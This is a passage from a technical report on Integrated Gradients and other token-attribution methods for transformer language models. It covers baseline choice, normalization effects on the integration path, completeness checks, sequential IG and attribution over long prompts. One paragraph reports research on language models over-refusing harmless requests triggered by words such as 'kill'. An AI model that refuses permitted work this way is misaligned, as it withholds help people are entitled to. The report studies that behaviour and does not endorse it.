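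| IMDB | 0.186, 0.534 | 0.169, 0.441 | 0.117, 0.302 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 0.208, 0.341 | 0.151, 0.354 | 0.201, 0.307 |

The mask did better in all nine cases. The control is gradient times input, a simpler method that needs no baseline. Its comprehensiveness differed by less than 0.01 between the two sets of results, so that test seems to have stayed the same. The log-odds test, which records the change in log probability after replacing the top words, did change. For BERT on SST2, the control's log-odds went from −0.454 to −0.263, probably because the replacement token changed along with the baseline. These measures are averages for the highest-scoring words, so they don't show which baseline gives the other words the right sign.

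The choice of baseline also matters inside the model. In *LIG*, Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) applied IG separately to the attention and feed-forward parts of each BERT layer, then checked how well the combined scores matched IG for the whole layer. The attention baseline affected the match much more than the feed-forward baseline did. Among the best configurations, switching between two feed-forward baselines changed the average mismatch by at most about 0.001.

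### Where normalization puts the change

Llama, Qwen and many other recent language models use RMSNorm, which rescales each token's vector before the attention and feed-forward blocks. For a vector *x* with *d* numbers, it computes

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = g\odot\frac{x}{\sqrt{m+\varepsilon}}, \qquad m=\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2$$

where *g* is a list of learned weights, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. On a straight path from a zero baseline, the input is α*x*. Substituting this gives

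$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\alpha x)=r(\alpha)\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x), \qquad r(\alpha)=\alpha\sqrt{\frac{m+\varepsilon}{\alpha^2m+\varepsilon}}$$

Without ε, *r* would equal 1 for every α above zero, so a word at 1% strength would have the same normalized vector as the full word. With ε, *r* rises from 0 to nearly 1 around α = √(ε/*m*). If ε is 10⁻⁶ and the numbers in the embedding have a root mean square of 0.1, this rise happens around α = 0.01. The normalized vector then has 71% of its final size at α = 0.01, 98% at 0.05 and 99.5% at 0.1.

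Suppose the target output is proportional to the normalized vector. Almost all of the change then happens in the first twentieth of the path, and evenly spaced steps can miss it. Taking the gradient at the end of each step gives these totals:

| Number of steps | Share of the true total |
|---|---|
| 20 | 4.6% |
| 50 | 23% |
| 300 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 95% |

Taking the gradient at the start of each step instead makes the 20-step total about five times too large, because the huge gradient at the baseline is applied across the whole first step.

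Uneven steps solve this numerical problem. Setting 20 points at α = (*k*/20)⁴ bunches them near the baseline. When each gradient is also weighted by the local spacing, the total is more than 99.9% of the true value. The scores still depend mainly on the part of the path that least resembles text, regardless of the number of steps.

BERT and GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean and adds a learned constant but is just as insensitive to scale. Two features of transformers reduce the crowding, though.

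Residual connections add each block's output to the block's input as it was before normalization. Early on the path, the input α*x* is small, but the block works on a normalized copy, so its output *a* can already be close to full size. The direction of the sum α*x* + *a* therefore keeps changing as α grows. If *x* is (1, 0) and *a* stays at (0, 1), rescaling the sum to length 1 gives a first number of 0.10 at α = 0.1, 0.45 at α = 0.5 and 0.71 at α = 1. The next normalization layer passes on this gradual change. How much the residual connections help depends on how large the embedding is compared with the blocks' outputs.

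Position embeddings can help too. BERT and GPT-2 add a vector *p* for each position to the word embedding *x*. If the user scales only the word embeddings, the first normalization layer receives α*x* + *p*, whose direction changes gradually as α increases, unless *p* is very small. If the user scales the sum of the two, the crowding returns. Llama and Qwen add nothing to the word embeddings and instead encode positions by rotating vectors inside the attention blocks, so the first normalization layer receives exactly α*x*.

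A mask baseline largely avoids the problem, because a straight line between two nonzero vectors passes close to zero only if they point in nearly opposite directions.

### What the completeness error can detect

The completeness error is the sum of the scores minus the difference between the two outputs. In the RMSNorm example, a user who checked it would see that 20 even steps had missed 95% of the change. A large error means that the computed scores aren't the true IG scores.

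We can conclude much less from a small error. When Enguehard increased the number of IG steps from 50 to 250 for BERT on SST2, the error fell from 0.304 to 0.055, but comprehensiveness only rose from 0.345 to 0.352. Sufficiency, the drop in probability when only the top words remain, got slightly worse, from 0.352 to 0.355. Sanyal and Ren had also noticed that extra steps reduce the error without improving the results.

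This is expected because the check tests only the total. Moving 0.3 from one word's score to another's leaves the total unchanged, and errors on different words can cancel. Passing the check rules out a large error in the total but doesn't show whether IG divides it correctly between the words.

The check also passes when every score is zero. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, give an example with the function

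$$f(x_1,x_2)=\max(0,\;x_1+x_2-2)$$

They take (−1, −1) as the baseline and (0, 0) as the input. Along the path, $x_1+x_2-2$ rises from −4 to −2, so the output and both gradients stay at 0. Both scores are therefore 0, and so is the difference between the two outputs. Yet raising $x_1$ to 2.1 would change the output to 0.1.

Replacing either input with its baseline value leaves the output at 0, so the zero scores agree with the leave-one-out effects, although Pramanik and colleagues present them as a failure of IG. The scores don't show what a larger input would do, but IG isn't meant to measure that. A user who wants to know which changes would affect the output needs to test those changes.

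They extend the argument to smooth functions that are almost flat, where they say IG can give very small scores to inputs that matter. Completeness limits this too, because the exact scores can't all be close to zero if the output differs noticeably between the baseline and the input. If the computed total were close to zero in that case, the steps would have missed a sharp rise, and the completeness check would catch the error.

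### Early tokens and function words in Llama

A recent comparison suggests that the start of the path can dominate the scores in practice. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) proposes methods that use only the gradient at the real input, and compares one of them, Semantic Scope, with zero-baseline IG. For a sentence that Llama-3.2 1B continues with "liberal", Semantic Scope gave the most weight to "Columbia", while IG gave far more to tokens near the beginning of the text.

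To find out why, they measured the size of each token's gradient at several points on the path. At about 1% strength, the gradients were large and concentrated on the earliest tokens, shrinking roughly exponentially with position. At intermediate strengths, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients.

Liu and colleagues blame attention sinks, the tendency of language models to attend heavily to the first few tokens whatever they contain. Normalization could also contribute. In the RMSNorm example, the normalized vector changes 100 times as fast at the baseline as it does on average along the path. Normalization might make the early gradients large while attention sinks determine which tokens receive them, but the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

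Liu and colleagues also score tokens differently from this report. They take the length of a token's IG vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, instead of adding the entries up. A length has no sign, and it can be large when the ordinary score is small. A token whose entries are 3 and −3 has a score of 0 but a length of 4.2, so a large length on an early token doesn't imply a large score. The path analysis uses only one sentence, and the claim that "Columbia" was its decisive word is the researchers' own interpretation.

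They did run a larger test on six models, using 1,000 passages from LAMBADA, a benchmark in which the model must predict a passage's last word. They removed the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens and measured the change in the log probability of the correct word, so more negative numbers are better. They replaced the removed tokens with zeros in one version and with padding in the other. The table compares IG with gradient times input, both measured by length.

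| Model | IG, zeros | Gradient times input, zeros | IG, padding | Gradient times input, padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | −1.19 | −1.28 | −1.36 | −1.61 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | −0.69 | −1.12 | −0.77 | −1.32 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −1.71 | −1.72 | −2.06 | −2.06 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.80 | −1.81 |
| Gemma-3 1B | −0.69 | −1.56 | −0.81 | −0.80 |
| Gemma-3 4B | −1.50 | −1.70 | −0.51 | −0.51 |

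IG was clearly worse for the larger Llama model and no different for the two Qwen models. For the smaller Gemma model, it was far behind when zeros replaced the tokens but level when padding did, so that gap depends as much on the test as on IG. On a translation task, IG had the best result of any method for Gemma-3 4B with zeros, but not with padding.

Liu and colleagues think the distortion at low strengths probably contributed to IG's weaker results. However, this test used 20 evenly spaced steps starting at α = 0.05, so it never sampled the region around 0.01 where they saw the strongest concentration. They don't report the completeness error. If Llama's output changes as early on the path as in the RMSNorm example, these results describe a coarse approximation of IG, and finer steps might improve or worsen them.

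### Paths that stay close to words

Discretized IG, the method that Sanyal and Ren propose, replaces the straight line with a path that passes near real words. It builds the path backwards, from the word to the baseline:

1. Find the word's nearest neighbors in the vocabulary and choose one as an anchor.
2. Keep each of the anchor's numbers that lies between the word's value and the baseline's. Replace any other number with the word's value, moved 1/*m* of the way towards the baseline, where *m* is the number of steps.
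3. Use the adjusted anchor as a path point, and start the next search from the original anchor.
4. Once the path is complete, multiply the gradient at each point by the distance to the next point, and add up the results.

For example, with a baseline of (0, 0), a word at (1.0, 0.8), an anchor at (0.7, 0.9) and ten steps, the anchor's first number is within range and stays at 0.7. The second is too large, so it becomes 0.8 − 0.08 = 0.72, giving the path point (0.7, 0.72). One version of the method selects the neighbor that needs the smallest adjustment, and another selects the one with the most numbers already in range.

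The first version reduced the word-approximation error for DistilBERT on SST2 from 0.344 to 0.229 and raised comprehensiveness from 0.248 to 0.310. Sanyal and Ren report that their method beat IG and three other gradient methods in eight of nine model-dataset combinations, all except RoBERTa on IMDB. People also found its explanations more plausible on average.

These gains came with a padding baseline. When Enguehard repeated the comparison with a mask baseline, plain IG had higher comprehensiveness than Discretized IG in all nine combinations, for example 0.445 versus 0.384 for DistilBERT on SST2. Changing the baseline helped more than moving the path closer to words, which weakens the case that distance from real words was the main problem.

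Enguehard also disputes the second step, which Sanyal and Ren consider necessary for approximating the integral. A path can double back and still give scores that add up to the right total.

Uniform Discretized IG (2024) is a later method with the same aim. Bau Lab says it follows a nonlinear path close to actual word embeddings and outperforms IG on sentiment analysis and question answering, but gives no figures.

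Neither method is designed to remove any of the three surprises. All the words still move together, so "very" still shares its effect with "good", and editing one word can still change another's score. Signs can be wrong even if every point on the path is real text. Suppose we add the words of "not bad" one at a time, in both orders. Adding "bad" changes the output by −2 when it comes first and by +1 when it comes second. The average is −0.5, the same as its score under zero-baseline IG. Points between real words can also cause wrong signs, but in this example the interaction between "not" and "bad" causes the wrong sign.

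A discretized path can remove the part of an unexpected score that comes from vectors unlike any word. But users give up the straight line and the axioms that single it out. The scores also depend on which neighbors the search picks, and Sanyal and Ren's two versions gave different results.

### Changing one word at a time

Sequential IG, mentioned earlier as a way to avoid wrong signs, uses a separate baseline for each word. The baseline $\bar{x}^{\,i}$ for word *i* is the full sentence with only that word replaced by a mask. Enguehard computes IG along the straight line from this baseline to the sentence and sums over the word's dimensions *j*.

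For an exact integral, the result simplifies. Only word *i* moves, so by the chain rule its gradients times its movement give the rate at which the whole output changes along the path:

$$\sum_j (x_{ij}-\bar{x}_{ij})\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(\bar{x}^{\,i}+\alpha(x-\bar{x}^{\,i})\big)}{\partial x_{ij}}\,d\alpha=\int_0^1\frac{d}{d\alpha}F\big(\bar{x}^{\,i}+\alpha(x-\bar{x}^{\,i})\big)\,d\alpha=F(x)-F(\bar{x}^{\,i})$$

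The right-hand side is the leave-one-out effect of replacing the word with the mask. The total depends only on the model's output at these two endpoints, so strange behavior between them can't affect it. For a 25-word sentence, 50 steps per word take 1,250 gradient computations. Running the model on the original sentence and 25 masked copies gives the same totals exactly.

(Enguehard's appendix claims that sequential IG can give different scores to two identical words in a model that treats them interchangeably. The formula rules this out, since masking either word would lower the output by the same amount.)

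With mask baselines, sequential IG had higher comprehensiveness than IG in seven of the nine model and dataset combinations. For BERT on SST2, it scored 0.392, compared with 0.345 for IG. With only 10 steps per word, it still scored 0.373, compared with 0.352 for IG with 250 steps. Comprehensiveness favors sequential IG because both measure what happens when words are missing. IG scored higher for RoBERTa on IMDB and for DistilBERT on Rotten Tomatoes, perhaps because the test removes a fifth of the words together, and the effects of words measured one at a time don't sum to their combined effect.

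Sequential IG removes two of the surprises. "Very" in "very good" gets a score of 1, its full effect, instead of half that, and the sign of a word's score always matches the effect of masking it. The score of an unedited word can still change, but only when the effect of masking that word has changed.

This last point does not hold when the method normalizes the scores, as Enguehard does by dividing them by their overall magnitude. Suppose two words have effects of 2 and 1, and an edit to the second word changes its effect to 3. If the magnitude is the Euclidean norm of the word scores, the first word's score falls from 0.89 to 0.55, although its effect is still 2. Normalization keeps the signs and order of the scores within a sentence but makes scores from different sentences incomparable.

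Sequential IG does not satisfy completeness. For BERT on SST2, the sum of its scores missed the difference in model output between the sentence and the fully masked baseline by 4.82, compared with 0.304 for IG. Using more steps can't eliminate this error, because the method counts each interaction once for every word involved. The scores also have the same weakness under saturation as leave-one-out effects.

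### A baseline that the model has learned

Another approach is to train the model to handle its baseline. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) does this with Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model. The model learns to restore masked tokens rather than always predicting the next one. The share of masked tokens varies at random from none to all, separately for each block of text.

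Madsen and colleagues use the mask embedding as the baseline for IG. They argue that an explanation is faithful only if its scores predict the effect of changing the input and training has prepared the model for such changes. Most language models that generate text from left to right have no mask token, and Madsen and colleagues argue that these models never learned to treat zero vectors or padding as missing information. BERT learned to handle masks on only some of the words in a sentence, so a fully masked baseline is unusual even for BERT. Steerling-8B has seen blocks with every token masked in training.

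They also describe the IG path as running through states that occurred in training, but this is true only of its two ends. In training, each position held either a whole token or a whole mask, never a mixture such as 60% mask and 40% "good". A sentence of 10 tokens has 1,024 possible patterns of masked and visible tokens, all of which the training procedure could produce. The straight path includes only two of them, the fully masked sentence and the complete one.

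A path that reveals the tokens one at a time would stay on inputs like those the model was trained on. Averaging over many random orders would estimate the Baseline Shapley scores, which still add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the input and the baseline. This would take many more runs of the model, and it would still divide the effect of each interaction among the words involved.

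A trained mask therefore makes the comparison with the baseline more meaningful, but sign reversals, unexpected scores for intensifiers and shifts on unedited tokens can all still occur. It also requires a model trained with masking, although Madsen and colleagues point out that masking words during fine-tuning can prepare an existing model for the same comparison.

Madsen and colleagues define a token's influence as the change in the logit when a mask replaces that token alone. Their IG formula gives the path for one token but doesn't specify whether the others move too. If the others stay in place, the method is sequential IG, and the exact scores match the definition. If all the tokens start as masks, the scores can differ widely from the defined influence. In the mask row of the "not bad" table, IG gives "bad" a score of 0.25, but masking it lowers the output by 1.

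## Long inputs: scores spread over irrelevant and structural tokens

A prompt to a current language model may contain thousands of tokens, most of them unrelated to the answer. Errors too small to notice on individual tokens can then add up to a large total.

### How small errors add up

Suppose the relevant words hold a total score of 1 and each irrelevant token has an error of 0.002 in absolute value.

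| Irrelevant tokens | Their total, ignoring signs | Their share of all scores |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 50% |
| 2,000 | 4 | 80% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 95% |

The completeness check can miss these errors. If half of the 10,000 errors are +0.002 and half are −0.002, they cancel, and the scores still add up to 1. Errors with random signs don't cancel exactly, but the size of their sum is typically only about 0.002 × √10,000 = 0.2. In a heat map the errors don't cancel, because each one colors its own token, and the irrelevant tokens have 20 times as much color in total as the relevant ones.

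Whether this misleads a reader depends on where the errors fall. Ten relevant words that score 0.1 each are 50 times as strong as a typical irrelevant token, so they stand out even among 10,000 irrelevant tokens. But if the same 20 units of error fall on just 200 function words and punctuation marks, each of those also scores 0.1 in absolute value and looks as important as a relevant word.

### The needle-in-a-haystack test

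Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, measured this spread using prompts whose relevant tokens they knew in advance. They adapted the needle-in-a-haystack test, which normally checks whether a model can find one fact in a long text. Each prompt begins with a system prompt telling the model to answer briefly from the document, followed by a long passage on an unrelated subject, such as an essay about a weekend on an island off the coast of Maine. The passage contains a secret message, "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'", and the prompt ends by asking for the password.

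The researchers first checked that the model answered correctly, then scored every input token for its influence on the word "Yin". They measured the hit ratio, which is the share of the total score that falls on the system prompt, the secret message and the question. They averaged it over messages placed between 10% and 90% of the way through the text.

The tests used prompts of up to 4,000 tokens for LLaMA-2-7B, and up to 10,000 for Mistral-7B-Instruct and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the hit ratios for Mistral as percentages.

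| Method | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for every token | 7.20 | 2.40 | 1.44 | 0.72 |
| Gradient norm (size of the gradient) | 10.22 | 3.23 | 2.41 | 1.17 |
| Gradient times input | 13.58 | 3.31 | 2.28 | 1.81 |
| TokenSHAP (sampled Shapley values) | 15.54 | 10.27 | 6.37 | 3.73 |
| TDD (internal states read as word predictions) | 13.28 | 9.23 | 5.51 | 4.39 |
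| AtMan (changes to attention) | 20.22 | 13.33 | 7.18 | 3.12 |
| AT2 (learned weights for attention heads) | 20.43 | 14.41 | 10.03 | 5.59 |
| Attention Bias Optimization | 45.34 | 27.77 | 18.92 | 15.43 |

At 10,000 tokens, the six older methods placed more than 94% of their total score on the irrelevant passage for both Mistral and the Qwen model. On LLaMA-2 at 4,000 tokens, gradient times input did slightly worse than giving every token the same score (1.68% against 1.88%).

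IG is not among these methods. Zhang and colleagues cite the original IG paper as the source for gradient times input, but their appendix defines that method as each embedding multiplied by its gradient at the real input. The result is therefore only indirect evidence about IG, which, with a zero baseline, gives the same scores only if the gradients stay constant along the path.

### What a low hit ratio means

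A method's hit ratio can fall in longer prompts even as the method gets better at telling relevant tokens from irrelevant ones. The first row of the table implies that about 72 tokens in each prompt counted as relevant. On that estimate, AT2 scored the average relevant token 3.3 times as high as the average irrelevant one at 1,000 tokens and 8.2 times as high at 10,000, but the number of irrelevant tokens grew faster than this score ratio. For gradient times input, the corresponding score ratios were only 2.0 and 2.5.

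In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used only the ranking of tokens, removing the lowest-scoring ones from long question-answering prompts and checking whether the model could still answer. When they removed half the tokens, Qwen3-14B answered 79.3% of the questions correctly with gradient times input and 45.5% with uninformative scores. When they removed 95%, accuracy was 9.8% with gradient times input, 36.2% with AT2 and 51.2% with Attention Bias Optimization. The models and prompts differ from those in the table, but a method with a poor hit ratio can evidently still help decide which half of a text to discard.

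The hit ratio also depends on how negative scores are handled. Zhang and colleagues scaled each method's scores to sum to one, but they don't mention negative scores in their description. In the earlier example with 10,000 canceling errors, the hit ratio is 100% if the scores keep their signs and 4.8% if we take their absolute values before scaling.

In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) tested IG on prompts containing 10, 50 or 100 worked examples. All but one of the examples in each prompt fit two different rules. For instance, turning "aa" into "aaaa" could mean adding two letters or doubling them, while the decisive example, turning "vvv" into "vvvvv", can only mean adding two. The researchers added up the token scores within each example and checked whether the decisive example had the highest total.

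With 10 examples, IG did worse than the other gradient-based methods on all six tasks. The comparison was uneven, though, because the other methods explained the difference between the correct answer and the answer under the rival rule, while IG explained only the probability of the correct answer. For Gemma-2-2B, the accuracy of gradient-based methods held steady or improved with more examples, even though the chance of picking the decisive example at random fell from 10% to 1%. So longer inputs don't necessarily make the ranking worse, at least when the user scores whole examples.

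### Attention Bias Optimization

Zhang and colleagues developed their method from an experiment on a prompt containing three conflicting passwords, "Yin", "Vin" and "Kin". The model favored whichever password came first. When the researchers added a positive number to the attention scores of the second message's tokens, the probability of "Vin" rose from about 14% to about 40%, and the model eventually switched its answer.

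Attention Bias Optimization (ABO) searches for such additions automatically. It gives each input token a bias $\alpha_i$, adds it to that token's attention score in every head and layer, and adjusts the biases to minimize

$$-\log p(\text{answer}\mid x,\alpha)+\lambda\sum_i\sigma(\alpha_i)$$

where σ squeezes each bias into the range from 0 to 1. The first term rewards biases that make the answer more likely, and the second penalizes large ones. The learned biases serve as the scores. The search takes 50 to 200 steps, so its cost is in the same range as that of IG.

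ABO had the highest hit ratio in every setting of the test, but at 10,000 tokens it still placed about 85% of its total score on the irrelevant passage. A large ABO bias means that more attention to a token would make the answer more likely, whereas IG divides up the output the model already produces.

The formula also has no minimum. Attention weights depend only on the differences between attention scores, so subtracting the same amount from every bias reduces the penalty without changing the answer's probability. The learned biases therefore depend partly on where the search starts and stops. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that results vary between runs and attribute this to the difficulty of the optimization.

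### Do the distractors really have no influence?

The hit ratio counts every point on the irrelevant passage as an error. Zhang and colleagues justify this by the design of the prompt, in which the essay about Maine isn't needed to find the password. But a passage can be irrelevant in meaning and still affect the output. The essay takes attention away from the secret message, as in the earlier example, and changes the distance between the message and the question. If the essay lowers the probability of "Yin" from 0.99 to 0.95, a total score of −0.04 for its tokens would be correct.

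The best evidence for the assumption comes from experiments that remove sentences. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) called a sentence relevant if removing it changed the probability of a generated statement by at least a factor of two. In 95% of cases, at most 11 sentences met this standard for news summaries and at most 6 for question answering, even when the text contained hundreds of sentences. This suggests that few sentences matter much individually, but the others could still have a large combined effect. For example, 100 sentences that each change the probability by 1% can together change it by a factor of 2.7.

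IG can also give a nonzero score to a token whose removal has no effect. Let *s* be the strength of the secret message and *d* that of a distractor, and let the output be *s*(1 + *d* − *d*²). When the message is present, the output is 1 with or without the distractor. From a zero baseline, IG still gives the distractor −0.17 and the message 1.17, because a partly present distractor affects the output. The axiom that guarantees zero scores covers only inputs that the function doesn't depend on, and this function depends on *d*.

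### Why irrelevant tokens receive scores

Zhang and colleagues blame the misplaced scores on a confusion between attention and influence. In their heat map of AT2's scores at 1,000 tokens, much of the weight falls on punctuation and on function words such as "the", "is" and "of". This is one qualitative example from a method that computes its scores from attention weights, so it is weak evidence about IG. Several more specific explanations are possible, and some have more evidence than others.

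By an earlier theorem, attention must thin out over a long text if attention scores stay within a fixed range. This thinning may cause attribution scores to spread, but that remains a conjecture because Zhang and colleagues didn't track the two together. Researchers have measured a similar effect when tracing answers back to training documents. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), gradients for whole documents failed to isolate the relevant evidence, and discarding irrelevant tokens improved the results. The parallel is useful, but those gradients concern the model's training, not its input.

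*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) reports that IG scores usually spread fairly evenly over many tokens. The researchers used ten steps to explain internal activations rather than final outputs, and they didn't identify a cause. An even spread can also be accurate, since movie reviews, for example, often express sentiment through many words. IG was among the methods that became much less faithful on such reviews in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), but the difficulty there was ranking many relevant tokens, not ignoring irrelevant ones.

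Some tokens attract attention regardless of what they mean. Liu and colleagues suspected that this explains IG's high scores on early tokens in Llama, but it remains a conjecture. Attention heads also differ in which tokens they attend to. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), which introduced AT2, gives the example of a question about the length of a football player's field goals. One head focused on the three distances, while two others focused on apparently unrelated parts of the text. AT2 therefore learns a separate weight for each head from the effects of removing text, instead of averaging all the heads.

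*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examined which token scored highest in classifiers based on ModernBERT, a recent relative of BERT. IG gave periods the top score more often than commas, but its top scores were spread more evenly across positions than those of plain gradients. The bias varied with the attribution method, the type of model and the random seed used in training, so a high score on a period in one model is weak evidence of a general tendency.

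*Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) gives better evidence that models gather information at delimiters. The researchers set the internal states of selected tokens to zero. From layer 7 to layer 11, GPT-2 still performed well when they kept almost nothing but the states at periods and question marks, and very badly when they removed only those states. The pattern was weaker in other models. In Gemma, the states at punctuation marks were sufficient in three layers but were not both sufficient and necessary in any layer.

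This finding doesn't directly explain high IG scores on input tokens. The state at a period in layer 7 contains information from earlier words, and the gradient carries the credit for that information back to those words. The period's embedding gets a score only for what the period itself contributes, though that contribution may still be real. If the model passes on a fact *s* only when a delimiter *d* follows it, the output is the product *sd*, and IG gives each half the credit, just as "very" and "good" share their interaction. When researchers score internal states instead, as in the experiment where whitespace tokens ranked highly, the information stored at a delimiter counts towards the delimiter's score.

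Removing structural tokens from the input gives more direct evidence that they matter. In *LLM-Microscope* (2025), deleting punctuation and common function words consistently lowered accuracy, most of all on a task that requires finding facts in texts of about 4,000 tokens. Deleting them also produces unnatural text, which may account for some of the loss. Still, a high score on a comma isn't necessarily a mistake, just as the high scores on BERT's classification and separator tokens in essay grading weren't necessarily mistakes.

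Position strongly affects the scores from at least one other method, attention flow, which estimates influence by adding up all the routes information can take through the attention layers. In *RIFT* (2026), attention flow ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts given to Qwen3 models. Early tokens have more routes to the answer, so they get higher scores whatever they contain.

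IG shows no such fixed pattern. Its scores were skewed towards early tokens in the Llama example, but in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* they were usually too concentrated on the most recent token. Ye and colleagues found that on a simple recall task, IG identified the decisive example more often when that example appeared near the end. Part of any position effect may also come from the model, which actually relied on the first message in the three-password prompt.

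### Dividing scores by word frequency

If common words receive too much credit, one remedy is to reduce their scores. Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs*, use the formula

$$\mathrm{AdjIG}_i=\frac{\mathrm{IG}_i}{\mathrm{freq}(x_i)^{\beta}}$$

where freq is the word's frequency in English and β, which they set to 1, controls the strength of the correction. They were looking for words that make language models refuse harmless requests, such as "kill" in "How can I kill time on a long flight?" For each language model, they trained a small DeBERTa classifier to predict refusals, applied the adjusted scores to it, and used the three highest-scoring tokens to write new test prompts.

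The correction is very strong at β = 1. Suppose "the" makes up 5% of English text and "kill" 0.01%. If IG gives them 0.5 and 0.01, the adjusted scores are 10 and 100, so "kill" now scores ten times as high as "the". This suits a search for unusual trigger words, but it is harder to defend as an explanation because word frequency is a property of English, not of the model. The formula would reduce the score of "not" in "not bad" however much the model relied on it, and it would raise the scores of rare but irrelevant words. The adjusted scores also no longer satisfy completeness.

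Pu and colleagues evaluated the resulting prompts but did not evaluate the correction itself. Their most common triggers for Qwen and Gemma models include the word fragment "ians", and they attribute its presence to the models' safety training. Dividing by a very low frequency might also have moved the fragment up the list.

### Scoring sentences and longer spans

Summing IG scores within each sentence preserves completeness and lets errors of opposite sign cancel. Suppose the 10,000 irrelevant tokens form 400 sentences of 25 tokens, and their errors have random signs. The typical error for a sentence is then about 0.008, compared with 0.05 if every error had the same sign, so a relevant sentence with a score of 1 would be easy to find. The absolute scores of the irrelevant sentences add up to about 3.2 instead of 20, which reduces their share of the total from 95% to 76%.

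This benefit disappears if the user removes the signs before adding. Wang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, do so deliberately, because a wrong turn in a chain of reasoning can lower the probability of the correct answer and still be a necessary step towards it. For a segment *S* of *N* tokens, they compute

$$\mathrm{Strength}(S)=\frac{\sum_{t\in S}|\mathrm{IG}_t|}{\sqrt N},\qquad \mathrm{Consistency}(S)=\frac{\left|\sum_{t\in S}\mathrm{IG}_t\right|}{\sum_{t\in S}|\mathrm{IG}_t|}$$

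They keep segments with high strength and a consistency of at most 0.8, because they expect useful reasoning to mix support and correction. In reasoning traces from a 7-billion-parameter model, 30% to 40% of the segments accounted for over 80% of the total strength.

Small errors can pass both filters. If every token in a segment has an error of the same size, dividing by √*N* still gives a 400-token segment twice the strength of a 100-token one. If the signs are random, consistency is also low, about 0.08 for 100 tokens. When Wang and colleagues added segments to the prompt one at a time, the selected ones raised the model's confidence in the correct answer more than the others did. So the scores contained useful information, though length may have contributed to the selection.

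They reject leave-one-out for this purpose because later segments often repeat what earlier ones established, so removing an early segment may not change the answer. IG weakens all the segments together and can credit both the original step and its repetition, as it did with the redundant words in the tanh example.

IG isn't reliable in every model, even with sentence scores. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, inserted the sentence "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of math problems. They measured what fraction of the real sentences received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the total score. For IG with 20 steps, this was 55% in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model but only 16% in the 8-billion-parameter version. Replacing each sentence with end-of-sequence tokens and measuring the effect gave 24% and 26%,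 respectively. An even division among the real sentences scores best on this measure, although the model may not have used them equally. Still, the large difference between two related models is a reason to test IG on the model one wants to explain.

### Faster leave-one-out estimates

A user who wants to know what happens when a sentence is missing can measure it. The obstacle is cost, because a text with 400 sentences needs 401 runs of the model. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, combine several ways to reduce it:

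- Reuse the stored computations for all the text before the removed sentence. This halves the work in theory and made their tests about 1.6 times as fast.
- Remove whole paragraphs first, then test sentences only within the paragraphs that mattered most. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the effect of removing a paragraph had a correlation of 0.97 with the summed effects of removing its sentences.
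- Use a smaller model from the same family to estimate the effects. The correlation with the 70-billion-parameter model was 0.94 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.88 for one with 1 billion.
- Let the small model discard unimportant sentences, and measure only the rest with the large one.

Together these steps can make the calculation more than 300 times as fast. With the same amount of computation, the estimates identified the most influential sentences better than attention weights, gradient norms and the other methods tested. The comparison didn't include IG.

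Repeated information remains a problem. If two paragraphs contain the password, the paragraph stage may discard both. ContextCite reduces this problem by removing many random subsets of sentences and fitting a linear model to the results. For two interchangeable sentences, a linear fit over all four combinations of keeping and removing them gives each half the credit instead of zero. In one example with 98 sentences, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues needed only 32 random removals because few of the sentences mattered.

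These sentence scores can't show whether "very" or "not" has the right sign. To check this, a user can find the few sentences that affect the answer, then compare IG with leave-one-out on the words in them, keeping the rest of the prompt unchanged. The number of extra runs then depends on the length of those sentences rather than the whole prompt.

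## What tests of faithfulness have found

Leave-one-out can check the sign of any single score, but researchers have rarely tested Integrated Gradients (IG) that way. They usually rank an input's tokens by score, alter the highest-scoring ones and measure how much the output changes. Such tests show whether a method finds influential words, but they give little information about signs. Results for IG range from no better than random to faithful.

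### Deleting or keeping the top tokens

In a deletion test, researchers remove the highest-scoring tokens, run the model again and record the drop in the output, then repeat with more tokens removed. If the scores are faithful, the output should fall faster than when they remove tokens in a random order. A keeping test, also called insertion, starts from an empty input and adds the highest-scoring tokens first. The original prediction should return quickly if the scores are faithful.

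Wu and Ong (2021), in *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT*, ran a simple deletion test on four sentiment datasets. Compared with random deletion, plain gradients and gradient times input picked out influential words, while a method based on attention weights did little better than chance. They did not test IG, and their gradient scores had no sign because they used the length of each token's vector.

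Even with signed scores, a deletion test can miss wrong signs. Explaining the negative class in the earlier "not very good" model flips all the scores, so IG gives "not" 1.0, "very" −0.1 and "good" −0.5. The test removes "not" first, and the output for the negative class drops from 0.4 to −2, the largest drop any single deletion can cause. IG gets the best possible result, although "very" and "good" both have the wrong sign.

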